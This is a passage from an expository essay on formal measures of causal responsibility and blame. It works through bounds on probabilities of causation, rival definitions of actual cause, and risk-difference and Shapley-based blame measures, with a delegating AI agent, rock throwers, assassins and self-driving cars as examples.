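A covariate is any other feature of a case recorded in the data, such as a patient's age or the kind of task. Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, calculate the bounds separately for each value of a covariate and then average them. The averaged range is never wider than the overall range and is often narrower, because the overall formula uses the same term of the "min" and the same term of the "max" for everybody, while the separate formulas can use different terms for each group.

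They apply this to records of 192 breast cancer patients, treating a high level of a certain receptor as the "action", death as the outcome, and disease stage as the covariate. They assume that among patients at the same stage, receptor level is as good as random. Without data on stage, the share of patients for whom a high receptor level makes the difference between life and death is between 0 and 0.237. Using the stages lowers the upper bound to 0.168.

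The improvement comes entirely from the most advanced stage, where 60 per cent of patients with a high receptor level and 86 per cent of those with a low level died. Only 14 per cent of patients at that stage would have lived with a low level, so a high level can have been decisive for at most 14 per cent of them, not the full 60 per cent who died with one. For the same reason, the upper bound on the probability of necessity falls from 1 to 0.778. All the lower bounds stay at 0 because patients with a high level died less often at every stage.

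Covariates can narrow the bounds even when they aren't confounders, so they can help an agent that randomises its own choices. Suppose the delegating agent learns to recognise hard tasks, which are a fifth of the total. The other system fails at all of these, and the agent fails at 90 per cent. On the remaining tasks, the other system fails 12.5 per cent of the time and the agent 2.5 per cent. The overall failure rates are still 0.3 and 0.2, but the range for delegating is now 0.10 to 0.12. This is below the agent's limit of 0.15, so it may delegate.

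A different covariate could have the opposite effect. Half the work is coding and half is correspondence. If the other system fails at 60 per cent of coding tasks and the agent at 10 per cent, while the other system fails at no correspondence tasks and the agent at 30 per cent, the range becomes 0.25 to 0.30. An agent that applied its limit to each kind of task separately would keep the coding and could safely delegate the correspondence.

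Knowing more about the causal structure can narrow the range further. Earlier methods generally required a complete causal diagram, but *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) turns whatever is known into constraints on the same kind of optimisation problem. To use a set of covariates, a researcher needs to know only that the action doesn't affect any of them. The data on them can also come from separate sources. An agent with failure rates by type of task in one log and by time of day in another would get tighter bounds from both logs than from either alone, even if it had never seen the two recorded together.

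Xie and Li also use mediators, variables through which the action affects the outcome. In simulations their bounds are consistently narrower than Tian and Pearl's. But one of the constraints in the mediator version assumes that the outcome under one action is independent of the value the mediator would have had under another. This is a rung-three assumption, which no experiment could check.

Most of these results were first worked out for two actions and two outcomes. Shu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Identification of Probabilities of Causation*, give formulas for any number of each. In their example, doctors want to know what share of patients would do well on a first treatment, badly on a second and moderately on a third. They have a trial with 900 patients and records of 900 others who chose their own treatment. A patient who responds this way must appear in the records as doing well on the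 first treatment, badly on the second or moderately on the third, depending on which he chose. Only 529 of the 900 records match, so the share is at most 0.588. The lower bound is 0.509, compared with 0.428 from an earlier method, so the doctors can now say that most patients respond this way. Shu and colleagues prove that their bounds are always valid. They have checked that the bounds are as narrow as possible only for three or four values, and conjecture that the same is true in the remaining cases.

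### Recording what the agent would have done

The survey in the lawsuit was useful because it showed what people do when they choose for themselves. An agent that randomises its choices could record the same kind of information about itself by noting, before each randomisation, which option it is inclined to take. Sarvet and Stensrud call a patient's inclination the natural treatment value and treat it like any other covariate.

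Suppose the delegating agent, left to itself, would delegate half its tasks, and 5 per cent of each half would end badly. In trials, 30 per cent of all delegated tasks end badly. The half it would have delegated anyway contributes 2.5 percentage points, so the other 27.5 must come from the half it would have kept. This means 55 per cent of the tasks in that half would fail if delegated. The same subtraction works for the tasks it does itself.

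| The agent is inclined to | Ends badly if delegated | Ends badly if the agent does it | Expected responsibility for delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 5% | 35% | 0 to 0.05 |
| Do it itself | 55% | 5% | 0.50 to 0.55 |
| Either (average) | 30% | 20% | 0.25 to 0.30 |

The overall range has narrowed from 0.1–0.3 to 0.25–0.30, which rules out world A and, with it, monotonicity. An agent that judged delegation by the average would have to stop delegating. But an agent that takes its own inclination into account may delegate whenever it is inclined to, with a responsibility of at most 0.05. Its responsibility is high only when it delegates against its own judgment.

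With two options, an agent can calculate these figures by subtraction, using separate trials and records. With three or more, subtraction gives only a total for all the tasks on which the agent would have chosen something else. To get the figures themselves, it has to record which option it was inclined to choose and then randomise its choice in the same run.

Raghavan and Bareinboim give a general account of which distributions such experiments can sample from. They call a distribution realizable if an experimenter can draw samples from it through some sequence of physical actions, whatever the true model behind the causal graph. A distribution can be realizable without being identifiable from other data. Their algorithm goes through the variables in causal order, assigns the inputs that each mechanism needs, and fails if one mechanism would need two different inputs for the same case. They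 prove that it finds a sampling procedure whenever one exists.

Their example is an automated system that issues speeding tickets from camera footage. An auditor suspects that the system reacts to the car's colour as well as its speed. Colour may also affect speed, if other drivers react to a red car. The auditor can recolour a blue car red in the video to see what the system would do with a red car driven in exactly the same way. This works because colour reaches the drivers and the ticketing system by different routes. Neither expected but-for responsibility nor the probability of necessity is realizable, since both would require running the outcome's own mechanism twice on the same task.

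The follow-up paper by Raghavan and Bareinboim shows that quantities such experiments can't measure directly also can't be identified from a causal graph alone, even with all the data the experiments could provide. The theorem assumes that no probability is exactly zero, so it doesn't conflict with the verdict on Mr. A. But they also prove that the additional data can tighten the bounds on some of these quantities, and their simulations show a meaningful improvement.

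How much an agent gains from recording its inclinations is hard to predict. Li and Pearl calculate the expected gain from adding records to a trial, assuming that every feasible value of the relevant summary of the records is equally likely. The gain is largest when both options have about even odds. For the delegating agent, their formulas give an expected rise of 0.08 in the lower bound and an expected fall of 0.04 in the upper bound. These two figures rest on separate assumptions, and adding them overstates the likely gain. For the vaccine, adding the corresponding figures would have predicted a range only about 0.01 wide, but the actual range was 0.08 wide.

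An inclination may also carry no information. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), records of past choices and new experiments agree when everything that influences the choice is either on record or is noise unconnected to the other hidden factors. The inclination then adds no information beyond the covariates. The delegating agent as first described, whose choices had nothing to do with the hidden number U, would find the same 30 and 20 per cent in both rows of the table, so its range would stay at 0.1 to 0.3.

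Software agents often come close to meeting the condition, since their operators can log everything that goes into a decision. The logs may still be too detailed to use directly, because a long context hardly ever occurs twice and an agent can't estimate a failure rate from one case. The option the agent was inclined to choose summarizes that context and has only as many possible values as there are options, so the agent can collect enough cases of each to estimate the rates.

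## Two rock throwers: the same outcomes, different responsibility

Even without hidden noise, an agent may be unable to work out its responsibility. In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, nothing is random, and everyone knows how each case would have gone had someone acted differently. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers had not. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't. By the but-for test, neither of them did, because the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown.

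Chockler and Halpern compare two models of the story. Model 1 has three variables: whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws, and whether the bottle breaks. The bottle breaks if either of them throws. Model 2 adds two more variables, for whether each rock hits the bottle. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's doesn't hit. The bottle breaks if either rock hits it.

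| Suzy throws | Billy throws | Bottle in model 1 | Whose rock hits in model 2 | Bottle in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Breaks | Suzy's | Breaks |
| Yes | No | Breaks | Suzy's | Breaks |
| No | Yes | Breaks | Billy's | Breaks |
| No | No | Survives | Neither | Survives |

The models predict the same result in every row. They therefore also give the same answer about what would have happened had either child acted differently, since that result is in another row. For the throws and the bottle, the models match on all three rungs, unlike worlds A and B in the delegation example. But when both children throw, Billy's degree of responsibility for the broken bottle is 1/2 in model 1 and 0 in model 2.

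### The test for each thrower

In an election, we only needed to count how many voters would have to switch sides. When one cause preempts another, we need the full definition behind Chockler and Halpern's measure, which has two conditions. First, the outcome must depend on the action under some setting of other variables. Second, if the agent acts under that setting, the outcome must still occur even if we return any of the variables we did not set to their actual values. Only variables that the setting changes from their actual values count towards k.

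In model 1, suppose that Billy doesn't throw. The bottle then breaks if and only if Suzy throws, so one change makes her throw decisive and her responsibility is 1/2. The second condition also holds, because the only variable left to restore to its actual value is the bottle, which was broken anyway. By symmetry, Billy's responsibility is also 1/2.

In model 2, we can try the same thing for Billy by supposing that Suzy doesn't throw. The bottle then depends on his throw, as the first condition requires. But Billy's rock didn't actually hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed while he throws and Suzy doesn't, the bottle survives, which violates the second condition. No other setting helps, because Billy's throw can affect the bottle only if his rock hits it and Suzy's doesn't. In any such setting, the bottle survives once we suppose his rock doesn't hit it, so his responsibility is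 0.

To test Suzy's responsibility, we can hold Billy's throw and his miss fixed. If she had not thrown, and his rock had still missed, the bottle would have survived. This requires no other changes, so her responsibility is 1. But it is odd to imagine that Billy throws accurately and misses with nothing in his way, so Chockler and Halpern let a modeller declare some settings unreasonable. If the modeller rules this one out, we have to suppose that Billy doesn't throw, and Suzy's responsibility is 1/2 again.

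### Watching the rocks

Suppose Billy is deciding whether to throw, knowing that Suzy will. His world model predicts only whether the bottle will break. He gives probability p to the two rocks landing together, which would give each child responsibility 1/2. Otherwise he expects Suzy's rock to land first, which would give him responsibility 0. His expected responsibility for throwing is therefore p/2. Further rounds will not change p if he records only who threw and whether the bottle broke.

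So far Billy has the same problem as the delegating agent, but he can solve it by filming the rocks, since a camera can record which one hits first. The delegating agent had no such option, because no recording could have shown how a task would have gone had the agent done it itself.

According to Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, we can argue that one rival cause rather than another produced an outcome only if the model has a variable whose value depends on which of them did. For example, a lawyer might use the side of the body where the bullet entered to show that A's shot killed the victim and B's did not. We could also give the bottle variable three values, "intact", "broken by Suzy" and "broken by Billy", but Halpern thinks that this "borders on cheating", since whoever fills in the value must already know the cause.

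Chockler and Halpern also calculate Suzy's expected responsibility when she doesn't know what Billy has done or will do. She thinks four situations are equally likely: Billy has already broken the bottle, their rocks will land together, hers will land first, or he won't throw. Her responsibility in these situations is 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, which averages to 5/8. If the modeller rules out the unexplained miss, the third figure and the average both drop to 1/2. Suzy could use film of past rounds to correct her estimate of how often each situation occurs, but not to decide whether to allow the unexplained miss.

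The example is also unusually simple because neither thrower ever misses. If Billy sometimes missed, film of Suzy's rock hitting first would not always show whether his would have hit an intact bottle. Under the stricter rule, Suzy's responsibility would be 1 if his rock would have missed and 1/2 if it would have hit. The rung-three problem would then return, in addition to the question of what to record.

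### Which variables belong in the model

Film helps only someone who has already decided that it matters whose rock hits. According to *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011), once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and the modeller can in principle check them by intervening. But the choice of variables is partly subjective. An engineer asked for the cause of a traffic accident might name the design of the road, an educator the driver's poor training, and a sociologist the pub near the highway, and each could build a model in which that answer is right.

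Another of Hall's stories, which Halpern discusses, shows how the choice of variables can change who is responsible. Billy is in hospital with a chill he caught throwing rocks. The doctor assigned to him forgets to give him his medicine, and he is still ill the next day. The hospital has a hundred doctors, and any of them could have treated him. In a model with a variable for each doctor, Billy would have recovered if any one of them had stepped in, so every doctor's inaction is a but-for cause of his illness and has responsibility 1. A model with a variable only for the assigned doctor gives the other ninety-nine no responsibility. No data could decide between these models, because both are correct about what would have cured Billy.

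Responsibility also depends on which values a variable can take. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Nobody who voted for B is a cause of A's victory. But if a third candidate, C, was on the ballot and received no votes, the people who voted for B become causes of A's victory under the older Halpern–Pearl definitions, including the one Chockler and Halpern use. If eight of A's supporters had voted for C instead, a single B voter who also switched to C would have turned A's win into a tie. Because this requires eight other changes, that B voter's responsibility for A's victory is 1/9. Here an agent could learn that C was standing by checking the ballot paper, but not from a record of the votes alone.

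Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, shows that as a modeller keeps adding variables, the answer to whether one event caused another can alternate between yes and no forever, even if the new variables leave the relations among the original ones unchanged. The answer stops alternating if the model also ranks situations by how normal they are and the test for causation uses only situations at least as normal as the actual one. Under suitable assumptions about the ranking, new variables can then turn a cause into a non-cause, as happened to Billy's throw, but can't turn it back.

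A ranking of this kind also solves the problem of the ninety-nine doctors, since doctors don't normally treat patients assigned to somebody else. Halpern lists statistical frequency, moral rules and agreed conventions as possible sources for the ranking, but an agent can learn only the first of these by counting. He also admits that the ranking may give the modeller too much freedom, because for any claim that A caused B, the modeller can choose a ranking that makes it false.

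### The man who loaded the gun

Even people who agree on the model may disagree about responsibility, because they define causation differently. In the Loader example, from Hopkins and Pearl, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, but B doesn't shoot. C loads and shoots his own gun, and the prisoner dies. This example led to a revision of the Halpern–Pearl definition of causation.

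It seems wrong to say that A caused the death, but the earliest version of the definition, on which Chockler and Halpern's measure is based, counts A as a cause. If B had shot and C had not, the prisoner's life would have depended on whether A had loaded the gun. Getting to that situation takes two changes, so A's responsibility is 1/3. Halpern and Pearl later tightened the second condition of the test to exclude A.

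Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplifies the test so that it may hold other variables at their actual values but never change them. In model 2, if we hold fixed that Billy's rock misses and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Nothing we could hold fixed would make Billy's throw a cause. In model 1, neither throw alone is a cause, but the two together are, so each is "part of a cause". Halpern notes that what people call causes in everyday speech are often parts of causes in this sense. In the Loader example, A is neither a cause nor part of one.

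Beckers then changes the example so that C shoots only if B does not. The actual events are the same as before. But if A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, B's gun would have been empty, C would not have shot, and the prisoner would have lived. Changing only A's action would not have saved him, since C would still have shot, and neither would changing only B's, since B's gun was loaded. So under the modified definition, A's loading is part of a cause, together with B's not shooting.

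Beckers thinks this is a mistake. If A was not a cause before because B never fired, he should not become one because of a fact about when C shoots. In Beckers's own definition, a cause has to be a necessary member of a set of actual events that was enough to guarantee the outcome. A's loading could belong to such a set only together with B's shooting, which didn't happen. (The definition has a further, counterfactual condition, but A already fails this one.)

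| Definition | A's status if C shoots regardless | A's status if C shoots only when B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest Halpern–Pearl, with Chockler and Halpern's measure | Cause, responsibility 1/3 | Cause, responsibility 1/2 |
| Halpern's modified definition | Not a cause | Part of a cause |
| Beckers's definition | Not a cause | Not a cause |

Beckers's verdict is probably closer to how people would describe the killing, since A's bullet never left the gun. One argument for the opposite verdict is that, in the twisted version, the prisoner could survive only if B pulled the trigger of an empty gun, and A loaded it. Someone who loaded the gun knowing this would have ensured that the prisoner died whatever B did.

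In other cases the modified definition is the stricter one, so neither definition is simply more lenient than the other. Beckers discusses an example by Rosenberg and Glymour in which a gang leader orders his gang to join him in shooting someone, and they all fire at once. Any one bullet would have been enough. Under the modified definition only the leader is a cause, because nobody would have fired if he had acted otherwise, and his followers add nothing to that cause. Beckers's definition makes each follower a cause as well, which seems clearly better if the point is to hold people responsible. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

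### Which gaps data can close

Two people can therefore disagree about an agent's responsibility for quite different reasons, and more data help with only some of them.

| Source of disagreement | Example | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden noise | Would this task have gone well if the agent had done it itself? | Better records narrow the range; usually only an assumption removes it |
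| Choice of variables | Does it matter whose rock hits first? | A decision about what to include, then ordinary observation |
| Definition of cause | Did the loader help cause the death? | A decision about the definition |

Data on human judgement might guide the choice of definition by showing a designer which one the public would find natural. Halpern mentions some evidence that people assign responsibility by something like the count of changes, and a later argument that they also consider how many different ways there are to make the action decisive. An agent would learn nothing about which definition people find natural from watching prisoners and guns, however long it watched.

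An agent could assign probabilities to rival definitions of responsibility, as it does to rival models. If it gave equal weight to Beckers's definition and to Chockler and Halpern's measure, it would put the loader's responsibility in the twisted version at 1/4. But its designers would have to choose those weights, because the definitions don't lead to different predictions about what will happen.

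They could also avoid the disagreement by using a model with only one action and one outcome, where the two definitions agree. But when both children throw, such a model assigns Suzy and Billy zero responsibility for the broken bottle.

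## Two cars at a snowy junction: blame measured from experiments alone

Some measures of blame use only probabilities that an agent can learn by trying its options, so they give the same number in worlds A and B. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) proposes one for groups of agents and illustrates it with a road accident. Two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow, and each can brake or drive on. When car 1 brakes, it fails to stop 20 per cent of the time, and when car 2 brakes, it fails 60 per cent of the time. They crash if neither stops. On this occasion neither car brakes, and they crash.

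For every group of cars, Mu and Najib calculate how likely a crash would be if that group acted as it actually did and every other car did its best to prevent the crash.

| Cars that drive on | What the others do | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Both | – | 1 |
| Car 1 only | Car 2 brakes | 0.6 |
| Car 2 only | Car 1 brakes | 0.2 |
| Neither | Both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

They turn these four numbers into shares with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Both cars start out braking and switch to driving on one at a time. Each car's contribution is the rise in the probability of a crash when it switches, averaged over the two orders. If car 1 switches first, the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.6, and if it switches second, from 0.2 to 1.

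Car 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

Car 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

Car 1 has the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. The shares add up to 0.88 because the cars would have crashed 12 per cent of the time even if both had braked, and the measure assigns that part to neither car. If car 2 could always stop, the shares would become 0.4 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object to this use of the Shapley value because it can assign more blame to agents who contribute more to a joint task, which may not match people's intuitions about teamwork. Here, though, the contribution is to a crash, and it seems fair to expect more of the car that was better able to prevent it.

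### What a test track could measure

Mu and Najib's measure takes four crash probabilities as inputs, and experiments could supply all of them. Someone could send pairs of cars through a junction on a test track with both braking, only car 1 braking, only car 2 braking or neither braking, and count the crashes. Nobody would need to know whether a particular crash would have happened if car 1 had braked. The four inputs are therefore on rung two, and so are the shares. Mu and Najib call the measure counterfactual, and it does compare what the cars did with what they could have done instead, but it compares only probabilities.

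The same is true of interactions with many steps. The agents need to know how likely each next state is for every combination of actions, which they can learn by trying the combinations. Finding the best the others could do is then a standard optimisation problem for each group, but the number of groups doubles with each extra agent.

With a single agent, the measure is the probability of the bad outcome given the agent's action, minus the lowest probability the agent could have achieved. In another of Mu and Najib's examples, a car will certainly arrive late if it turns left and has a 20 per cent chance of arriving late if it turns right, so a car that turns left has responsibility 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for being late. The delegating agent's responsibility for delegating is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 in both world A and world B.

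Under this measure, an agent's responsibility can fall when the outcome is defined more broadly, even if the broader outcome is avoidable, although Mu and Najib argue otherwise. For example, suppose a speeding driver crashes half the time and otherwise arrives on time, while a slow driver never crashes but is late 40 per cent of the time. The speeding driver's responsibility is 0.5 for a crash but only 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for "a crash or a late arrival". An agent could therefore look less responsible because its designers described the harm more broadly.

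Mu and Najib also want agents to use the measure when they choose. They subtract a multiple of each car's responsibility from its payoff and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no car gains by deviating alone. In their solution the cars brake with probabilities 0.42 and 0.625, but these figures are unreliable because their formula gives a zero probability of a crash when neither car brakes. With the crash probabilities from the original example and the payoffs they list, car 1 would always brake, since it gains from braking even without the penalty. Car 2 would then brake only if the multiple were above 24, but they use 10. The threshold is this high because car 2's responsibility for driving on is only 0.08 when car 1 brakes.

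### Blame as a difference in risk

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a simpler comparison between two actions. Leaving costs aside, the blameworthiness of x for a bad outcome, relative to x′, is

max(0, P(Y_x = 1) − P(Y_x′ = 1)).

This measures blameworthiness by risk difference. Suppose six people will die if an agent does nothing. Pulling a lever would not help five of them but would cut the sixth person's risk of death to 0.2. An agent who does nothing has blame 0 for each of the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth. The probabilities can differ from the agent's own. For a driver who has had several beers and thinks he is safe, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities he should have had.

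They then adjust for the cost of the alternative. Bob could have saved Tom's life, but only by giving up his own. He did nothing, and Tom died. The risk difference is 1, yet few people would blame Bob. So they multiply the risk difference by

(N − extra cost of x′ over x) / N,

where the extra cost counts as zero if x′ is cheaper. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less the cost matters. If Bob's death has a cost of 10 and doing nothing costs nothing, his blame is 1/11, or about 0.09, when N is 11, and 0.99 when N is 1,000. When there are several alternatives, the agent's blame is the highest figure that any of them gives.

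No experiment can determine N, which expresses a moral judgement about how much sacrifice to expect of people. The costs are usually on rung two, because a trial can show what each action costs on average. This assumes that the cost lowers the agent's utility by an amount that doesn't depend on how everything else turns out. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition changes only the cost in a given case, to what it would have been under another action. If an injury were worse for a rescuer whose rescue failed, the calculation would combine the outcome of one action with the cost of another in the same case, and the adjustment could depend on rung three.

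Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not relate their measure to expected but-for responsibility, but the connection is easy to derive. As with the drug, cases that end badly either way add equally to both probabilities, so they cancel when we subtract one from the other:

P(Y_x = 1) − P(Y_x′ = 1) = P(Y_x = 1, Y_x′ = 0) − P(Y_x = 0, Y_x′ = 1).

The first term on the right is expected but-for responsibility, and the second is the share of cases that the action rescues. Without the cost adjustment, blameworthiness by risk difference is therefore the lower bound that a trial gives for expected but-for responsibility. Under monotonicity the action rescues nobody, so unadjusted blameworthiness equals expected but-for responsibility. The cost adjustment can only reduce blameworthiness further.

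| Choice | Blameworthiness by risk difference | Expected but-for responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the drug in the first section | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| Withholding that drug | 0 | 0.075 |
| Delegating in world A | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Delegating in world B | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A treatment that reverses every patient's fate | 0 | 0.5 |

In effect, the measure lets the people an action saves offset the people it harms. A health official choosing a policy for a whole population might accept this, but the family of a patient the treatment killed might not. A designer who applied the limit of 0.15 to this measure would let the agent delegate in both worlds, including the one where every delegated task that ends badly would have ended well if the agent had not delegated it.

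This problem does not show up at the junction because braking never causes a crash there. When car 2 drives on, car 1 raises the risk by 0.8, and 0.8 is also the probability that braking would have prevented the crash.

Qi and colleagues use the risk difference for a whole system, in which an AI model makes the decisions it is confident about and passes the rest to a human. They subtract the error rate of a human working alone from the system's error rate, and discount the difference if the system is cheaper to run. A trial of both arrangements would measure the error rates and the costs. If the system made wrong decisions 12 per cent of the time and the human 10 per cent, the system's blameworthiness before the discount would be 0.02.

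To assign responsibility for a particular wrong decision, however, they first decide whether it was avoidable, meaning that the human alone would have got it right. That is a rung-three question, and with those error rates the avoidable errors could be anything from 2 to 12 per cent of all decisions. In practice the answer rarely matters to their scheme, because it affects responsibility only when a human reviewed the case and the model's suggestion misled them. If the AI model didn't refer the case to a human, responsibility goes to the model and to whoever designed the referral rule either way.

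### Learning blame scores from records

If blame depends only on rung-two probabilities, a program should be able to learn it from data. Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, built a program that does this for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure. It learns a joint probability distribution over situations, decisions and outcomes from past records, and users can add logical rules that every case must obey. The model is structured so that the time a probability query takes grows only in proportion to the model's size.

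Past records are on rung one, so the program needs an assumption to reach rung two. Hammond and Belle assume that the recorded situation includes everything that directly influences the decision. The program can then compare outcomes within each kind of situation and average the results, as the statistician did with blood pressure. If the records contain no utilities, the program estimates them by assuming that people choose each option in proportion to the utility they expect from it.

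They tried the program on three kinds of decision:

| Domain | Data | Examples of blame scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before lung cancer treatment | 100,000 simulated records | 0.013 for relying on a CT scan, 0.000 for relying on a more specific surgical test |
| Allocating tasks to a virtual team | 7,446 records from a game with over 1,000 players | For missing the top rating for timeliness: 0.002 for not spreading tasks evenly, 0 for not allocating them at random |
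| Variants of the trolley problem | 360 survey answers | For diverting a train that may kill one's family: 0.264 if the probability that they are on the side track is 0.3, 0.554 if it is 0.6 |

The lung cancer scores concern patients whose cancer has not spread. A CT scan is more likely to wrongly suggest that it has, which leads doctors to choose the wrong treatment.

Hammond and Belle checked that the scores were zero where they should be and higher where more blame seemed appropriate. They admit that this does not measure accuracy, which might need an extensive survey of people's opinions. In the trolley survey, the model's most likely choice matched the majority's in all 30 scenarios, but this shows only that the model learned what people would do.

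The assumptions had less support in the team game. Players were not clearly happier with the results of the strategies they used more often, so there was little evidence for the assumption about utility. The assumption about causes also looks weak, because the only part of the situation recorded was the level of the game. Skilled players may choose different strategies and also get better results whatever they choose, which would make a strategy look better or worse than it is.

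The trolley scores also look too high. Hammond and Belle told participants that the switch works only 60 per cent of the time. Trying to divert the train therefore kills the family with probability 0.18 if the chance that they are on the side track is 0.3, and with probability 0.36 if that chance is 0.6. The risk difference can't exceed these values, and the cost adjustment can only lower it. Presumably few participants chose to send a train towards their own family, so the program had little data on what happens when someone does. This problem is likely to be general when learning blame from records, since people tend to avoid the actions that would earn them the most blame.

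### Killers who expect each other to shoot

Beckers discusses an example in which two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal. If each thought that the other might not shoot, each raised the probability of the victim's death and has some blame. But if each was certain that the other would shoot, the victim was going to die anyway, and the blameworthiness of both, measured by risk difference, is zero. Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody would be responsible.

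Expected but-for responsibility is also zero here, so moving up to rung three would not by itself fix the problem. Mu and Najib's measure avoids it while staying on rung two. The victim dies with probability 1 if at least one assassin shoots and 0 if neither does, so each assassin's share is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is also ½. Both measures take into account that the other assassin could have held fire, even if he was certain to shoot.

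But Mu and Najib's measure can't identify who actually killed the victim. Suppose the first assassin's bullet arrives earlier and the victim collapses before the second bullet hits. The probabilities of death are the same as before, so each assassin's share is still ½, just as each rock thrower had responsibility ½ in the model that left out whose rock hit first.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge the difficulty with groups. In their version of the tragedy of the commons, fish stocks collapse because too many fishermen fail to limit their catch. A fisherman who expects the others to overfish has little blame, because holding back would probably change nothing. If all N fishermen reasonably expect this, each might have far less blame than the intuitive 1/N, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call "somewhat disconcerting". They suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, whose blame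 would be close to 1, and dividing that blame among them with something like Chockler and Halpern's measure, but they leave the details to further research.

They are more willing to accept a score of zero in other cases. Suppose Jones votes for Smith, and the army would have installed Smith if he had lost. They think it reasonable that Jones has no blame for Smith's victory if the army was certain to succeed, though they doubt that anyone could be certain of this. They also treat intention as a separate part of moral responsibility, so someone can have zero blameworthiness for a death that he intended. The assassins' score of zero is easier to accept as one part of a verdict, but an agent that used only the risk difference would have no reason not to fire.

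### Causing the outcome or making it more likely

Beckers compares two tests for whether an agent should have acted differently. An agent fails Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test if another action would have made the outcome less likely. It fails the second test, which Beckers takes from the philosophers Braham and van Hees, if another action would have made the agent less likely to cause the outcome. Both assassins fail the second test, since a man who doesn't shoot can't have caused the death.

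Beckers shows that the tests can conflict. In one example, a bomb has three detonators, and two assassins each control one of its two switches. Detonator 1 works if only the first switch is on, detonator 2 works if only the second is on, and detonator 3 works whenever the first is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the first will turn his switch on.

| Second assassin's choice | First switch on (0.6) | First switch off (0.4) | Probability of an explosion | Probability that his choice causes it |
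|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns his switch on | Explodes through detonator 3, so he is not a cause | Explodes through detonator 2, so he is a cause | 1 | 0.4 |
| Leaves it off | Explodes through detonators 1 and 3, and his choice is a cause through detonator 1 | No explosion | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The second assassin turns his switch on, the first doesn't, and the bomb explodes. By Braham and van Hees's test, the second assassin did nothing wrong, because he chose the action less likely to cause the explosion. Yet he made the explosion certain, and it would not have happened without him. Beckers concludes that the probability of the outcome should come first, and that the probability of causing it should matter only when the agent can lower that probability without making the outcome more likely.

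On his definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome it caused if another action would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it. This makes both the bomber and the assassins responsible.

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. For an agent that is responsible and chose action a, it is

[P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if b)] + α × max(0, P(a causes the outcome) − P(b causes the outcome)).

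Here b is the action that makes the outcome least likely or, if several tie, whichever of them is least likely to cause it. The designer chooses the weight α. The first part is a risk difference, which is on rung two. The second part compares probabilities of causing the outcome, which are on rung three.

The bomber's degree of responsibility is 0.4 + α × 0 = 0.4, because the second difference is negative and counts as zero. For each assassin who was certain that the other would shoot, it is 0 + α × 1 = α, so all of his responsibility comes from the rung-three part. If one assassin was known to shoot 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and both shot, the reliable one would have 0.9 + α and the hesitant one 0.1 + α, because only the reliable one could expect his shot to decide the matter. Beckers notes that experiments by Kirfel and Lagnado found the same pattern in people's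 judgements. When either of two actions was enough for the outcome, people judged the agent who acted typically to be more responsible.

With only two options, much of the rung-three part turns out to be a risk difference as well. Beckers doesn't derive this, but it follows from his definitions. Every but-for cause is a cause on his account, so the probability of causing an outcome is expected but-for responsibility plus the probability of being a redundant cause, one without which the outcome would still have happened. The two but-for terms differ by exactly the risk difference. What remains is

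P(a causes the outcome) − P(b causes the outcome) = risk difference + P(a is a redundant cause) − P(b is a redundant cause).

For the bomber this is 0.4 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.2, and for each assassin it is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. A model with only an action and an outcome has no redundant causes, so the delegating agent's degree of responsibility is 0.1 × (1 + α) in both worlds, and the agent can calculate it from trials. In richer models, the agent also has to know how often its action would be a redundant cause. For the bomber, that depends on the detonators' wiring, which he could not learn by counting explosions.

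## A decision aid for human experts: limiting harm before deployment

Designers can try to cap a rung-three quantity before they release a system. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) do this in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* for software that helps an expert classify images by showing a list of possible labels, from which the expert must choose one.

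A classifier scores every label for the image. The list always includes the highest-scoring label and any other label that scores at least 1 − t, where t is a threshold the designer sets between 0 and 1. At t = 0 the list has one label, so the classifier in effect decides. At t = 1 it has every label, and the expert works as if there were no aid.

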